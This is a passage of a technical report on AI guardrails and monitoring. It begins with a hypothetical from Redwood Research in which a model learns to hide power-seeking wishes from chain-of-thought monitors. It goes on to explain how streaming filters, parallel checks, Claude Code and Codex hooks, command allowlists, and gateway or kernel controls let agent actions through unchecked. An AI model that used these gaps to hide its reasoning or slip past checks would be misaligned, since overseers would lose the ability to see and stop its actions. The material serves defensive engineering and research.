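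Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. It estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would have had if it knew only about the exposure. The tests rule out a large, general effect on how the models reason, but they are much weaker evidence against a narrow one.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the score only in those. Over time, the model might learn to leave out such wishes without otherwise changing its reasoning. The average agreement between graders would barely change, and the monitorability score might not change at all. Redwood gives roughly a 3% chance that training taught the affected models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying things.

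The grader comparison could also miss a small effect spread over all the affected trajectories. Two graders without access might disagree 3% of the time simply because their instructions differ. Against that background, OpenAI could not detect a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood therefore asks how much training it takes before such weak pressure changes a model, and tries to put a number on the amount:

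pressured share = share of trajectories exposed × share in which the reasoning changed the score

For the spread-out effect, this is 1.5% × 1%, or 0.015% of all training. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, which Redwood suggests only as a possibility, the pressure would have applied to 1.5 billion of them. For the hypothetical wish for power, the share is 1.5% × 0.1%, or 0.0015%, which is 150 million tokens. Redwood also gives 0.015% for this case, which is ten times too high. Either amount might exceed the training used in much of the published research on how quickly reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

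OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly answer the question, because most of them applied more pressure than the accident did. But they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a model might learn to omit a rare, heavily penalised admission much faster than it changes its general tone. Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with such admissions.

Even in Redwood's bad case, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because a model usually has to reason about such actions to plan them. Losing evidence about the model's goals would be worse. Researchers who found nothing alarming in its reasoning would be more reassured than they should be.

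OpenAI had sent Redwood an early draft, which it then revised to address Redwood's most important criticisms and answer its main questions. OpenAI staff also told Redwood that they considered the scenario with selectively lowered scores unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Redwood finds the published evidence reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI to have reported it fairly, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects that the company selected favourable results.

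Perfect redaction from now on would not restore reasoning that earlier training has altered. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood thinks this, or the spillover from training on visible replies, may well matter more than the small share of accidental grading. Similarly, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first learned to reason from transcripts of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, some models further back in this chain were trained in a way that gave them a reason to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

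## Checks that finish too late: streaming, parallel checks and changed state

A correct detection can also come too late to be useful. Most chatbots stream their replies, showing the text in small pieces while the model is still generating it. A detector usually needs a whole phrase, and often the words around it, to recognise anything. If the application displays the pieces in the meantime, a patient's phone number may already be on the screen by the time the detector finds it and the enforcement point stops the stream. With an agent, the check may finish after a tool has deleted a folder.

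These cases are handoff failures, because the policy required the number to stay hidden and the folder to stay in place. They are easy to miscount because the log contains a detection followed by a block. Only a record of when the text appeared or the tool ran would show that the block came too late.

### How much of a reply gets out

Suppose an application shows each token as soon as the model generates it, while a checker reads the reply in chunks. Let c be the chunk size in tokens, v the generation speed in tokens per second, and d the time in seconds that one check takes. In the worst case, the forbidden passage begins with the first token of a chunk. The checker has to wait for the chunk to fill, and by then the user has seen c tokens. The check then takes d seconds, during which the model adds another v × d tokens:

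worst-case exposure = c + v × d

If text streams at 100 tokens a second and each 200-token chunk takes half a second to check, the user sees 200 + 100 × 0.5 = 250 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, before the stream stops.

How much that matters depends on the rule. A phone number takes perhaps five to ten tokens, so even if it falls at the end of a chunk, the user reads all of it and another 50 tokens. A late stop is more useful against a long set of dangerous instructions, because the first 190 words may be mostly introduction.

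Smaller chunks reduce only the first term. Chunks of 50 tokens would cut the exposure to 100 tokens, but the application would need four times as many checks, each with less context. The other 50 tokens remain unless the check gets faster or the display waits for it.

The formula also assumes that the checker keeps up. If it handles one chunk at a time, d must not exceed c/v, the time a chunk takes to fill. A 40-token chunk fills in 0.4 seconds but takes 0.5 seconds to check, so the checker falls another 0.1 seconds behind with every chunk. After 2,000 tokens it is about five seconds late, which adds about 500 tokens to the exposure. Running several checks at once prevents this delay from building up.

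### Streaming modes in current products

An application can avoid the exposure by holding each chunk until it passes the check. The user then waits c/v + d for the first words, or 2.5 seconds with the numbers above.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the default, synchronous mode of Amazon's Bedrock service, in which the guardrail buffers one or more pieces of the reply and scans them before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, the guardrail sends the pieces immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks later pieces when it finds a violation. AWS warns that masking of sensitive information does not work in asynchronous mode. An operator who masks phone numbers and later switches to this mode to make the chatbot feel faster can no longer rely on the masking.

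Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. The default filter buffers the text and then either releases or blocks it. The asynchronous filter releases every token immediately, and Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens) of the violation, which is close to the worked example. In November 2023, Microsoft offered this mode only to approved customers because users might see harmful text before the filter flagged it (Microsoft, 2023). Any customer can now turn it on. Microsoft warns that its promise to back customers in copyright disputes may not apply if the filter flags protected material only after releasing it.

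With the asynchronous filter, the application has to remove flagged text it has already displayed. Microsoft sends it the positions of the text that each result covers, but they are too coarse for exact redaction. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song, and the flagged range runs from character 65 to 1,056. Microsoft also counts positions from the start of the prompt, so an application that reads them as positions in the reply will remove the wrong text. The positions are more useful for tracking the filter's progress. An application can show a reply immediately but wait for the filter to reach the end before saving the reply, emailing it or passing it to another program.

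NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails returns an error if a program tries to stream replies through output guardrails before the operator has enabled this. Once streaming is on, the default is to send each chunk before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The next chunk waits for the check, so the exposure has no v × d term. For a passage that begins in the chunk being checked, the exposure is at most that one chunk, which is 200 tokens by default.

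This default, "stream_first", saves less time than its name suggests, because in either mode the toolkit collects a full chunk before sending anything. With the numbers above, the first words appear after 2 seconds if the toolkit sends first and after 2.5 seconds if it checks first. Sending first therefore saves half a second, but the user may read up to 200 tokens of a reply that the guardrail then blocks.

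| Product and mode | Default | New text the user can see before its check finishes | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, synchronous | Yes | None | Works |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | No | Every piece until a scan finds a violation | Does not work |
| Azure, buffered | Yes | None | The filter releases or blocks text |
| Azure, asynchronous | No | About 1,000 characters | Left to the application |
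| NeMo, send first | Yes, once streaming is on | One chunk | Streaming does not apply rewrites |
| NeMo, check first | No | None | Streaming does not apply rewrites |

The LiteLLM gateway offers two more extreme modes when it uses Bedrock. By default, it withholds the entire reply until one scan passes, then delivers it all at once. A 1,000-token reply generated at 100 tokens a second would keep the user waiting more than ten seconds. An alternative audit mode streams the reply as it is generated and scans it only at the end, so the user can receive all of a harmful reply before the scan flags it. LiteLLM accurately calls this mode "detect-and-log, not prevention", but the stream of a flagged reply still ends with the guardrail's block message. Someone who counts block messages would therefore count the reply as blocked even though the user had already received it.

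### Matches split between two pieces

Checking a stream in chunks creates the same problem at the boundaries as splitting a long document for checking. NVIDIA's toolkit uses the same remedy, overlapping the chunks by including the last 50 tokens of each one when it checks the next.

Overlap solves the detection problem but only part of the enforcement problem. Suppose the operator checks each chunk before sending it. A chunk that ends with "555-", the start of a phone number, passes and goes to the user. The next check reads the complete number and blocks the new chunk, but the user has already seen the first three digits. NVIDIA's assurance that users never see blocked content in this mode is therefore true of the new chunk but not of the repeated tokens. The loss is small with a phone number, but if a paragraph's meaning becomes clear only in its last sentence, the user may have read most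 of it before the check blocks the rest.

To close this gap, the software has to hold back the end of each piece as well as re-read it. If the longest possible match is L characters, the software must withhold the last L − 1, because a match could have started there and not yet be complete. For phone numbers of up to 20 characters, that means 19 characters, or about 0.05 seconds of text at 100 tokens a second. Web addresses have no practical maximum length, and a language model that judges meaning has no L at all, so any fixed amount is a compromise for those checks.

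One of Liao's 18 cases concerns stream redaction in LangChain. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* documents a component that finds email addresses, card numbers, web addresses and two kinds of network address, and can block, redact, mask or hash them. The clinic would have to add its own pattern for phone numbers. The component's main check runs after the model has finished and corrects the message in the agent's stored state, but a program that displays the stream has already received the text. Without a separate check on the stream, the user reads the email address while the stored conversation contains only a placeholder, and an auditor reading it would conclude that redaction worked. Liao found that ordinary functional tests passed in this case even though the canary exposed a fault.

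The repair was probably a change from May 2026. Its history appears in *feat(langchain): redact streamed PII in flight on `PIIMiddleware`*, a page on CodSpeed, a service that measures code performance. The page lists nine commits made within about three hours. The first version apparently released text at each space, but the developer soon removed that rule, presumably because card numbers often contain spaces. Other commits made the detector read all the text accumulated so far, extended redaction to an older event format, closed a way around the "block" setting, and held back text in tool-call arguments as well.

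The number of corrections is understandable, because the same email address can leave an agent by several routes. LangChain's component now covers streamed text, the arguments of tool calls, events that report a tool's progress, and snapshots of the agent's state. Each route has its own format, and the formats change. Version 1.7.0 of LangChain's core library began sending only the new part of a tool call's arguments with each event, instead of repeating the earlier parts. A redactor written for the old format could treat each fragment as the complete arguments and miss an address split between two fragments. The component now accepts both formats, but output checking is still off by default, so without further settings it checks only what users send to the model.

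Another approach is to withhold text only where a secret is likely. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* lets ordinary text through until it meets a chosen start marker, holds everything up to a stop marker, and sends a replacement message instead. If the reply ends before the stop marker arrives, the filter still replaces the text it was holding, so it fails closed. It also sends the replacement and resets when its buffer reaches a limit, which is 8,192 bytes by default. Operators should test what happens to the rest of a longer passage, because the filter resets before the stop marker arrives. The filter also misses sensitive text that has no markers, such as a phone number in an ordinary sentence.

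### Checks that run alongside an agent

Some frameworks start the agent and the check at the same time to reduce the user's wait. This is the default (`runInParallel: true`) for checks on user input in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. In the SDK's *Guardrails* documentation, OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check flags the input.

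Suppose a user's message would lead the agent to delete a folder, and the input check takes 1.5 seconds. The model requests the deletion after 0.9 seconds and the tool finishes 0.1 seconds later. Half a second after that, the guardrail correctly flags the message, and the SDK raises an error and halts the run. In general, the action is complete before the verdict whenever

time to the tool call + time the tool takes < time the check takes

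A faster model makes this more likely, even if the guardrail stays the same. Stopping the run does not restore the folder, and the application receives an error with the same name as when the guardrail stops the run in time.

Setting the option to false makes the agent wait for the check. In the example, this adds 1.5 seconds per request, not per tool call. That delay seems worth accepting for an agent that deletes files. For a chatbot that only answers questions, or an agent whose tools only read public data, the parallel default does little harm beyond wasting some computation when a check triggers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends waiting when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. OpenAI's own examples of input guardrails set the option to false, so developers who copy them get the safer behaviour, but those who leave the option out get the parallel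 default.

A check attached to the tool avoids this race because it runs before each call. The SDK offers such checks for tools that developers define as functions. The SDK can also pause a run until a person approves a call, and the application can save the run's state and resume it later. This prevents the tool from running too early, but the facts behind the approval can change before the run resumes. For example, a manager might approve cancelling an order on Friday, and the customer might add something to it before the application resumes the run on Monday.

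### Approved once, changed before use

Security researchers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, assumes that it stays the same, and acts after it has changed. In the classic example, a program verifies that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. The gap between the two steps may be a tiny fraction of a second in an ordinary program, but it is often a second or more in an agent, because the model has to read the result of one tool call before it requests the next.

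*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in language model agents. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, removing the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They judged 56 of the remaining 66 tasks potentially vulnerable because an earlier call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. This definition is broad enough that it would seem to include an agent that finds a free hour in a calendar and then books it, although the likely result if the calendar changes in between is a double booking, not an attack.

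Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of tasks with vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable.
- State integrity monitoring uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o compiles from the tools' descriptions. The monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent itself planned.
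- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into a single tool, so that the model does not have to think between the two steps. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The drop from 12% to 8% amounts to only about three of the 66 tasks, from roughly eight to five. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. It may include only what the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, most of the vulnerable sequences ran unnoticed both before and after the countermeasures were added.

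The shorter gap is more convincing, at least against accidents. If unrelated changes arrive at random, a gap that is 95% shorter will contain about 95% fewer of them. But an attacker who controls the data can change it however short the gap is. A website, for example, can return one page when the agent checks it and another when the agent uses it. Fusing the check and the use into one step also prevents the model from considering the check's result before the agent acts. This suits a check that code can decide, such as whether an account has enough money, but would not suit one that needs the model to read an email and judge it. A more thorough remedy is to ensure the agent uses the exact object that passed the check.

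Few papers study this problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and placed only two in this category. One is the study by Lilienthal and Hong. The other, follow-up work on browser agents, found the race to be common and exploitable in ten open-source agents and on many real websites. A page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks, so a button that was safe to press may have moved or changed its function.

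Rashidi traces several other weaknesses to the same practice of checking something once and trusting it from then on. An agent may keep a permission after the subtask that needed it has ended, or a user may approve a plugin that later changes. PORTICO, one system in the survey, addresses the first problem by issuing permissions for a limited time and withdrawing them when the subtask ends.

Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could let an action happen before the user had decided whether to allow it. The program asks users whether they trust a project, but older versions could run an untrusted project's code before the user had accepted, or let a malicious project extract data, including the keys that give access to Anthropic's models. Refusing at that point would not have undone the harm. Anthropic has patched both flaws.

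### Policy updates that arrive late

A rule can change while the system is running. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* explains that operators can group guardrails into policies and attach them to particular teams, access keys or models. The gateway applies a copy of these rules held in memory. If an operator updates a policy but the copy doesn't change, the gateway keeps enforcing the old rule even though the settings show the new one.

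One of Liao's four LiteLLM cases is a failure of this kind. A rule update did not take effect in the running gateway, which kept making decisions under the old policy. The repair tied the check to the current rule. At the clinic, an operator might add phone numbers to the list of forbidden items, see the new rule in the settings, and assume it is active. Tests of the detector and of the blocking code could both pass, since each does what its own copy of the policy requires. A restart might also load the new rule and hide the fault from anyone who investigates later.

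Some delay is normal because many systems poll a database, meaning they check it for changes at regular intervals. A process that polls every 30 seconds and handles 100 requests a second will check up to 3,000 requests against the old rule after each update, and 1,500 on average. If several processes share the traffic, they switch at different moments, and two identical messages may briefly get different verdicts. Polling more often shortens this period but adds work. One guardrail fix in LiteLLM 1.89.3 stopped the software from setting up guardrails again from the database at every poll. An operator can plan around a known delay, but in the case Liao reproduced, waiting longer would not have helped if nothing triggered the missing update.

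Turbot's *azure-redis v5.3.1* (2026) reports a similar fault outside AI, in software that checks companies' cloud settings. The software compiled several policies into a list of approved network addresses but did not rebuild the list when those policies changed, so it compared current settings with outdated rules.

When the detector and the enforcement point store their rules separately, the order of an update matters too. Suppose the clinic adds a category for appointment codes. If the detector is updated first, it starts returning a label that the enforcement point has no action for, and the outcome depends on whether the enforcement point fails open or closed. If the enforcement point is updated first, it only holds an instruction it does not need yet. The operator should therefore add a new category to the enforcement point first, and remove an old one from the detector first.

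## Hooks and gateways that check an agent's actions

A check with current rules and enough time to finish still gives no protection if the agent's framework never runs it or misinterprets its result. Operators usually put such checks in a hook or a gateway. A hook runs inside the harness, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. A gateway is a separate server that sits between the harness and its tools and inspects the calls that pass through it.

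### What a hook receives and returns

Claude Code runs a hook called PreToolUse before each tool call. According to Anthropic, the hook receives a record with the session ID, the current folder, the permission mode, the tool's name and its arguments. For a shell command, the arguments include its full text and sometimes the model's description of it. The record also points to a file with the conversation so far. Claude Code writes that file with a delay, so a hook that reads it to judge what the user wanted may miss the latest turn.

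The hook can return one of four decisions: "allow", "deny", "ask" (let the user decide) or "defer" (end the turn so that another program can resume the call later). If several hooks return different decisions, "deny" takes precedence, then "defer", then "ask". A script can also return a decision through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends.

| How the hook ends | Default result | Result with "onFailure" set to "block" |
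|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 with a "deny" decision | Call stops | Call stops |
| Exit code 0 with no decision | Call goes ahead | Call goes ahead |
| Exit code 2 | Call stops | Call stops |
| Exit code 1, or any other code, with no valid decision | Call goes ahead with a warning | Call stops |
| Missing script or unreadable output | Call goes ahead with a warning | Call stops |
| Timeout, after ten minutes by default | Call goes ahead | Call stops |

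"Goes ahead" here means that the call continues to the ordinary permission rules, which may still stop it.

Unix programs usually report failure with exit code 1, so a developer could easily write a policy script that exits with 1 when it finds a violation. Claude Code would then show a warning but could still carry out the action, such as deleting a folder, even though the script had correctly flagged it. Web services used as hooks have a similar problem. A service might answer a dangerous request with HTTP's "forbidden" status, but Claude Code treats any status outside the success range as an error and goes ahead with the call. To block the call, the service has to return a success status and put the denial in the response body.

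Failing open is reasonable for hooks that only keep logs or tidy up code, since a crash in one of them should not halt the work. But Claude Code also uses hooks for safety rules, and the operator has to set "onFailure" separately for each hook. Version 2.1.295 introduced the setting.

The default can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A PreToolUse script that fails will block the call on a Windows computer without Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands. If someone later installs Git Bash as part of Git for Windows, the same script can start letting calls through when it fails. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers write hooks as functions, and these hooks block the call when they time out.

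An exit code's effect also depends on when the hook runs. If the hook runs before a tool call, code 2 blocks the call. If it runs afterward, the tool has already run, so Claude Code only shows the model the hook's error message. If it runs when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, Claude Code ignores code 2 and asks anyway.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has similar hooks but handles some hook outputs differently. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Hooks*, exit code 2 or a "deny" decision blocked a call, as in Claude Code, but Codex did not support "ask" before a tool call. It marked the hook as failed, reported the error and continued with the call. Codex also sets some of Claude Code's environment variables so that existing plugin hooks work, which makes it natural to reuse a Claude Code hook that asks the user before every deletion. Codex would then go ahead with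 the deletion without asking, unless another check stopped it.

A hook can also rewrite a tool's arguments, so an action can change after it has been approved. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier on Anthropic's server reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook then changes the arguments, the call about to run is different from the one the server reviewed. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can deny the changed call and let the model resubmit it for review. If the hook tries to change the resubmitted call, Claude Code drops the change and runs the call as reviewed.

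### Configured hooks that do not run

Each hook has a matcher, a pattern that selects the tools the hook applies to, and a small mistake in the matcher can disable the hook. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In Claude Code, an MCP tool's full name includes both its server's name and its own. Claude Code compares the matcher with this full name, so a matcher that contains only the server's name matches none of the server's tools. The operator has to add a wildcard to match them.

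A correct matcher can also fail on another computer. On Windows without Git Bash, Claude runs shell commands through the PowerShell tool, so a hook for the Bash tool never runs. Windows separates folders with backslashes, so a hook that searches for a path written with forward slashes won't match it or block the action.

Some data reach the model without a tool call. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents directly. A hook on the file-reading tool does not run, but a permission rule that denies reading the file still applies. If an operator protects a password file with only a hook, the user, though not the agent, can therefore bypass it by mentioning the file this way.

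Codex skips new or changed hooks until the user has reviewed them, except for hooks that an administrator manages. This protects users from malicious projects that include their own hooks. But when a developer corrects the definition of a safety hook, Codex also skips that hook until someone approves the new version. Codex prints a warning at startup when hooks need review.

In two of the cases Liao reproduced, the framework did not carry out a stop that the operator had configured. In CrewAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents, an enforcement hook did not fire. In Haystack, a tool ran past the point where the framework should have stopped it. Ordinary functional tests passed in both cases, since an agent that skips a safety stop can still finish its task. As with the NeMo fault, checking only what was visible to the monitor would not have exposed the Haystack fault.

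CrewAI now has one way to register hooks, and the same rules apply at every point in a run where hooks can act. Developers can still use the older functions for single points, and CrewAI runs both kinds of hook in one ordered chain on the same engine. This leaves fewer places where a new feature can omit some of the hooks, but any code that starts a tool without calling the engine would still bypass all of them.

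### Command text and the shell that runs it

Many hooks and permission rules decide by looking at the text of a shell command. Several things happen between that text and its effect:

1. The model writes a line of text.
2. The harness compares the line with its rules.
3. The shell splits the line into separate commands, fills in variables and runs any commands nested inside others.
4. The operating system starts each program with a list of arguments.
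5. The programs read, change or delete files, open network connections and perhaps start other programs.

A rule at the second step depends on a prediction of what later steps will do, and it can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's study of 118 failures by coding agents, describes a guard against a version-control command that throws away uncommitted work. The guard's pattern matched only when the dangerous part of the command came immediately after the program's name. The program also accepts general options in that position, so the guard missed commands that used them.

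Anthropic's documentation includes a sample hook that blocks any command starting with "rm", the Unix command for deleting files. The script would miss an "rm" that follows another command on the same line, and it would block "rmdir", which removes only empty folders. The script is meant to teach exit codes, but a developer who copies it into a real project gets both errors.

Three flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, allowed commands to get around its allowlist, the list of commands it may run without approval. OpenClaw's developers patched them as three separate bugs between 22 and 24 February 2026, but *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that software can determine what a command will do by analysing its text. In one case, the checker and the shell treated certain characters inside quotation marks differently, so the checker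 overlooked a nested command that the shell then ran. The patch for that flaw brings the two readings closer together but still relies on the same assumption.

Vendors have responded by making their checkers read commands more like a shell does. According to its *Permission Rules*, CodeBuddy, another coding agent, splits a line into separate commands and checks each one. A deny or ask rule applies if any command matches, while an allow rule applies only if every command does. Otherwise, one harmless command at the start of a line could get everything after it approved. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and uses the first match, so a broad permission cannot override a specific ban.

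The checker also needs a rule for lines it cannot parse. Claude Code lets operators limit a hook to certain commands, and if it cannot work out which commands a line contains, it runs the hook anyway. According to the PraisonAI project, its agent framework instead treats a line it cannot parse as a single command and checks it with its older matching method. This keeps existing rules as strong as they were. But one of PraisonAI's sample policies denies deletions and allows everything else. That policy would allow an unreadable line that starts with a harmless command and ends with a deletion.

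OpenAI explains that Codex applies its rules to the list of arguments a program would receive, not to the raw command line. This avoids many ambiguities about spaces and quotation marks. But when the program is itself a shell, a whole line of commands may arrive as one argument, so Codex treats such calls specially. Developers can also attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against them when it loads the rule.

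Parsing a command, even perfectly, does not reveal what the program it runs will do. A project's test command looks the same whether its files contain ordinary tests or code that deletes the user's documents. Course slides from UT Austin therefore distinguish permission rules, which act on tool calls, from sandboxes, which use the operating system to limit the files and network connections a program can reach. Those limits apply even when the agent is wrong about what its command does.

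### How much of an agent's activity a control can check

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured which of an agent's actions different controls actually evaluate. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a control:

- no control at all;
- a gateway for tool servers that the agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web;
- the same gateway, with a block on direct network connections;
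- the same arrangement, with the gateway also relaying calls to tool servers on the agent's own computer;
- the harness's own permission checks;
- the harness's checks together with an HTTP gateway;
- a policy engine inside the harness;
- a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open a file or a connection.

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out which placements check which paths. In the table, "depends" means the answer varies with how the operator set up the system. The harness column covers the harness's own checks without a gateway, those checks with a gateway, and the policy engine, because the researchers gave the same answers for all three.

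| Path | HTTP gateway | With network block | With local tool servers too | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tool code in the harness that opens files or connections itself | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | Blocked | No | Yes |
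| Request to a helper service on the same computer | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through its standard input | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through another channel | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
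| Job left with a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Program that keeps running after the call ends | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | No | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | No | Yes |

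A simple gateway is certain to check one path, while the harness is certain to check five and the kernel 13. No placement achieves complete mediation. Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel, so using a gateway as well as the harness's checks would still miss them.

The table probably understates what the harness can check. Toyoda and colleagues mark file access by a tool's own code as unchecked, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples. But PreToolUse hooks run before those tools and receive the file's path, so they can block an edit, though they cannot confirm that the tool then touches only that file. The table also seems to understate what the harness and gateway can check together. A gateway alone may check a call that one tool makes to a tool server, and there is no obvious reason it would stop when the harness also runs checks.

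### What the controls checked in practice

To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions on real systems. Seven were tool calls, made over HTTP or to a local tool server. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct network connections or read credentials. Each time, a program replayed the actions through Pi, an agent harness, without using a language model.

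The controls were real products where possible. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the main gateway, and the harness placements used Pi's own mechanisms. The kernel placement used ActPlane, a control introduced in *ActPlane* (2026) that relies on eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.

A control's log cannot include actions the control missed, so Toyoda and colleagues used a separate sensor to record kernel-level activity and checked each control's recorded decisions against it. They classified an action as checked if the control had evaluated it, bypassed if it took effect without evaluation, and prevented if something outside the policy stopped it. Before each run, they confirmed that the control could refuse an action.

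The HTTP gateway evaluated only the HTTP tool calls. The network block stopped two direct connections, and extending the gateway to local tool servers let it evaluate the remaining tool calls. Together, the harness's checks and a gateway evaluated both classes of tool call, but the other eight actions took effect without evaluation in every run. An operator who read only the two controls' logs would have seen a decision for every tool call and no sign of the other eight actions.

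ActPlane's results were almost the reverse. It evaluated seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one new process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message. As the table indicates, a kernel control could check tool calls, but only if its developers have attached hooks to the channels that carry them. ActPlane's documentation describes the gap that let the network message through.

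The harness and gateway covered the seven tool calls, and ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, so an operator who ran all three could expect to evaluate 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way but did not measure this combination.

These counts depend on which actions were chosen for the test. More file operations and fewer tool calls would have made ActPlane look better and the gateway worse, so "eight of 15" does not estimate the share of a working agent's actions that escape the harness's checks. The 15 actions also used only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the table is based on analysis. For instance, the eight actions that the harness's checks missed included process starts, although the table lists the harness as checking programs that it starts. The test apparently started those processes from inside a tool's code, which counts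 as a different path, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary shell commands.

"Checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, and the control may still have decided wrongly. In the formula for end-to-end recall, this coverage affects d, the share of harmful items whose evidence reaches the detector. The experiment provides almost no evidence about the detector's miss rate or handoff failures. In the ActPlane run, one denial held, which shows that the control can stop a process but not how reliably it does.

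Leaving out the model made the comparison cleaner, because every control faced the same actions. But a real agent may try another route after a refusal, and its mix of actions depends on its task. The results seem stable across software and hardware. A second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi with the HTTP gateway, and two types of processor gave the same counts wherever Toyoda and colleagues compared them. ActPlane was harder to deploy, because it loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

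### Coverage and detail

Placements that cover more actions tend to provide less information about each one. A gateway receives the full content of a tool call, and a harness also has access to the session and the tool's name. A kernel control can detect which file a process opened or which address it connected to, along with the process's history, but it doesn't receive the message content or the name of the tool call that led to the event. It also picks up events from unrelated programs on the same computer, so someone has to match its events with the harness's records to find out what the agent did.

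Suppose a clinic lets an agent send emails but forbids including another patient's phone number. A gateway to the email tool can search the text for numbers. A control in the operating system's kernel would detect only a connection to the mail server, which looks the same whether or not the email is allowed. The kernel is a better place to enforce a rule that the agent must never delete patient records, because it can block a deletion from a shell command, a project script or a background program. However, it couldn't determine whether a doctor had asked for a particular record to be removed.

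In its own evaluation, ActPlane prevented 74% of the behaviours that had been unsafe without it, across 361 safety tasks, and made runs 1.9% to 8.4% slower. It produced the correct outcome for rule violations 2.0 to 3.2 times as often as the alternatives, which included filters on prompts, pattern matching on tool calls, and a kernel control that blocked actions without giving the agent an explanation. ActPlane does give an explanation, so the agent has a chance to choose a permitted route. But it targets rules about single events and sequences of events, which make up 45% of the policies in its dataset. For rules about content, *ActPlane* recommends tools that examine code without running it.

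Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified, largely from documentation, use placements with narrower coverage. A gateway is easier to add than a kernel control, which has to run on the same machine as the agent. For some paths, the operator can avoid choosing between coverage and detail by closing the path. If an agent has no legitimate reason to open direct network connections, the operator can block them all without knowing what they contain.

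## Recognition and action inside a single model

When a single language model both recognises a problem and decides how to respond, its response can still contradict what it recognised. A guardrail model may describe a danger accurately and then label the text safe. A chatbot may answer harmful requests even though its internal activity clearly separates them from harmless ones. Repairing the hooks and gateways around the model does not prevent these failures, because they happen inside it.

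### Guardrail models that give reasons

Some guardrail models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. At the clinic, such a model might write that a reply contains another patient's phone number and that the policy forbids this, then give the verdict "safe". The surrounding software carries out the verdict correctly, so the number goes to the user.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term under-enforcement for cases where a model identifies a harm in its reasons but gives a verdict of safe. In over-enforcement, the model judges the text acceptable in its reasons but gives a verdict of unsafe. If the reasons count as the detector's result, under-enforcement is a handoff failure and over-enforcement is an unflagged action. An operator can't reliably catch either by searching the reasons for words such as "harmful", because a sound explanation of why a text is safe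 often mentions the harm it rules out.

Wang and colleagues measure the problem with a consistency score:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

Policy grounding measures how correctly the reasons apply the written safety policy to the text. Decision entailment measures how well the verdict follows from the reasons, and λ sets the weight of each part. The phone-number example would score high on grounding and very low on entailment. A model that misreads the policy and then follows its own misreading would score very low on grounding and high on entailment.

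The training method has two steps:
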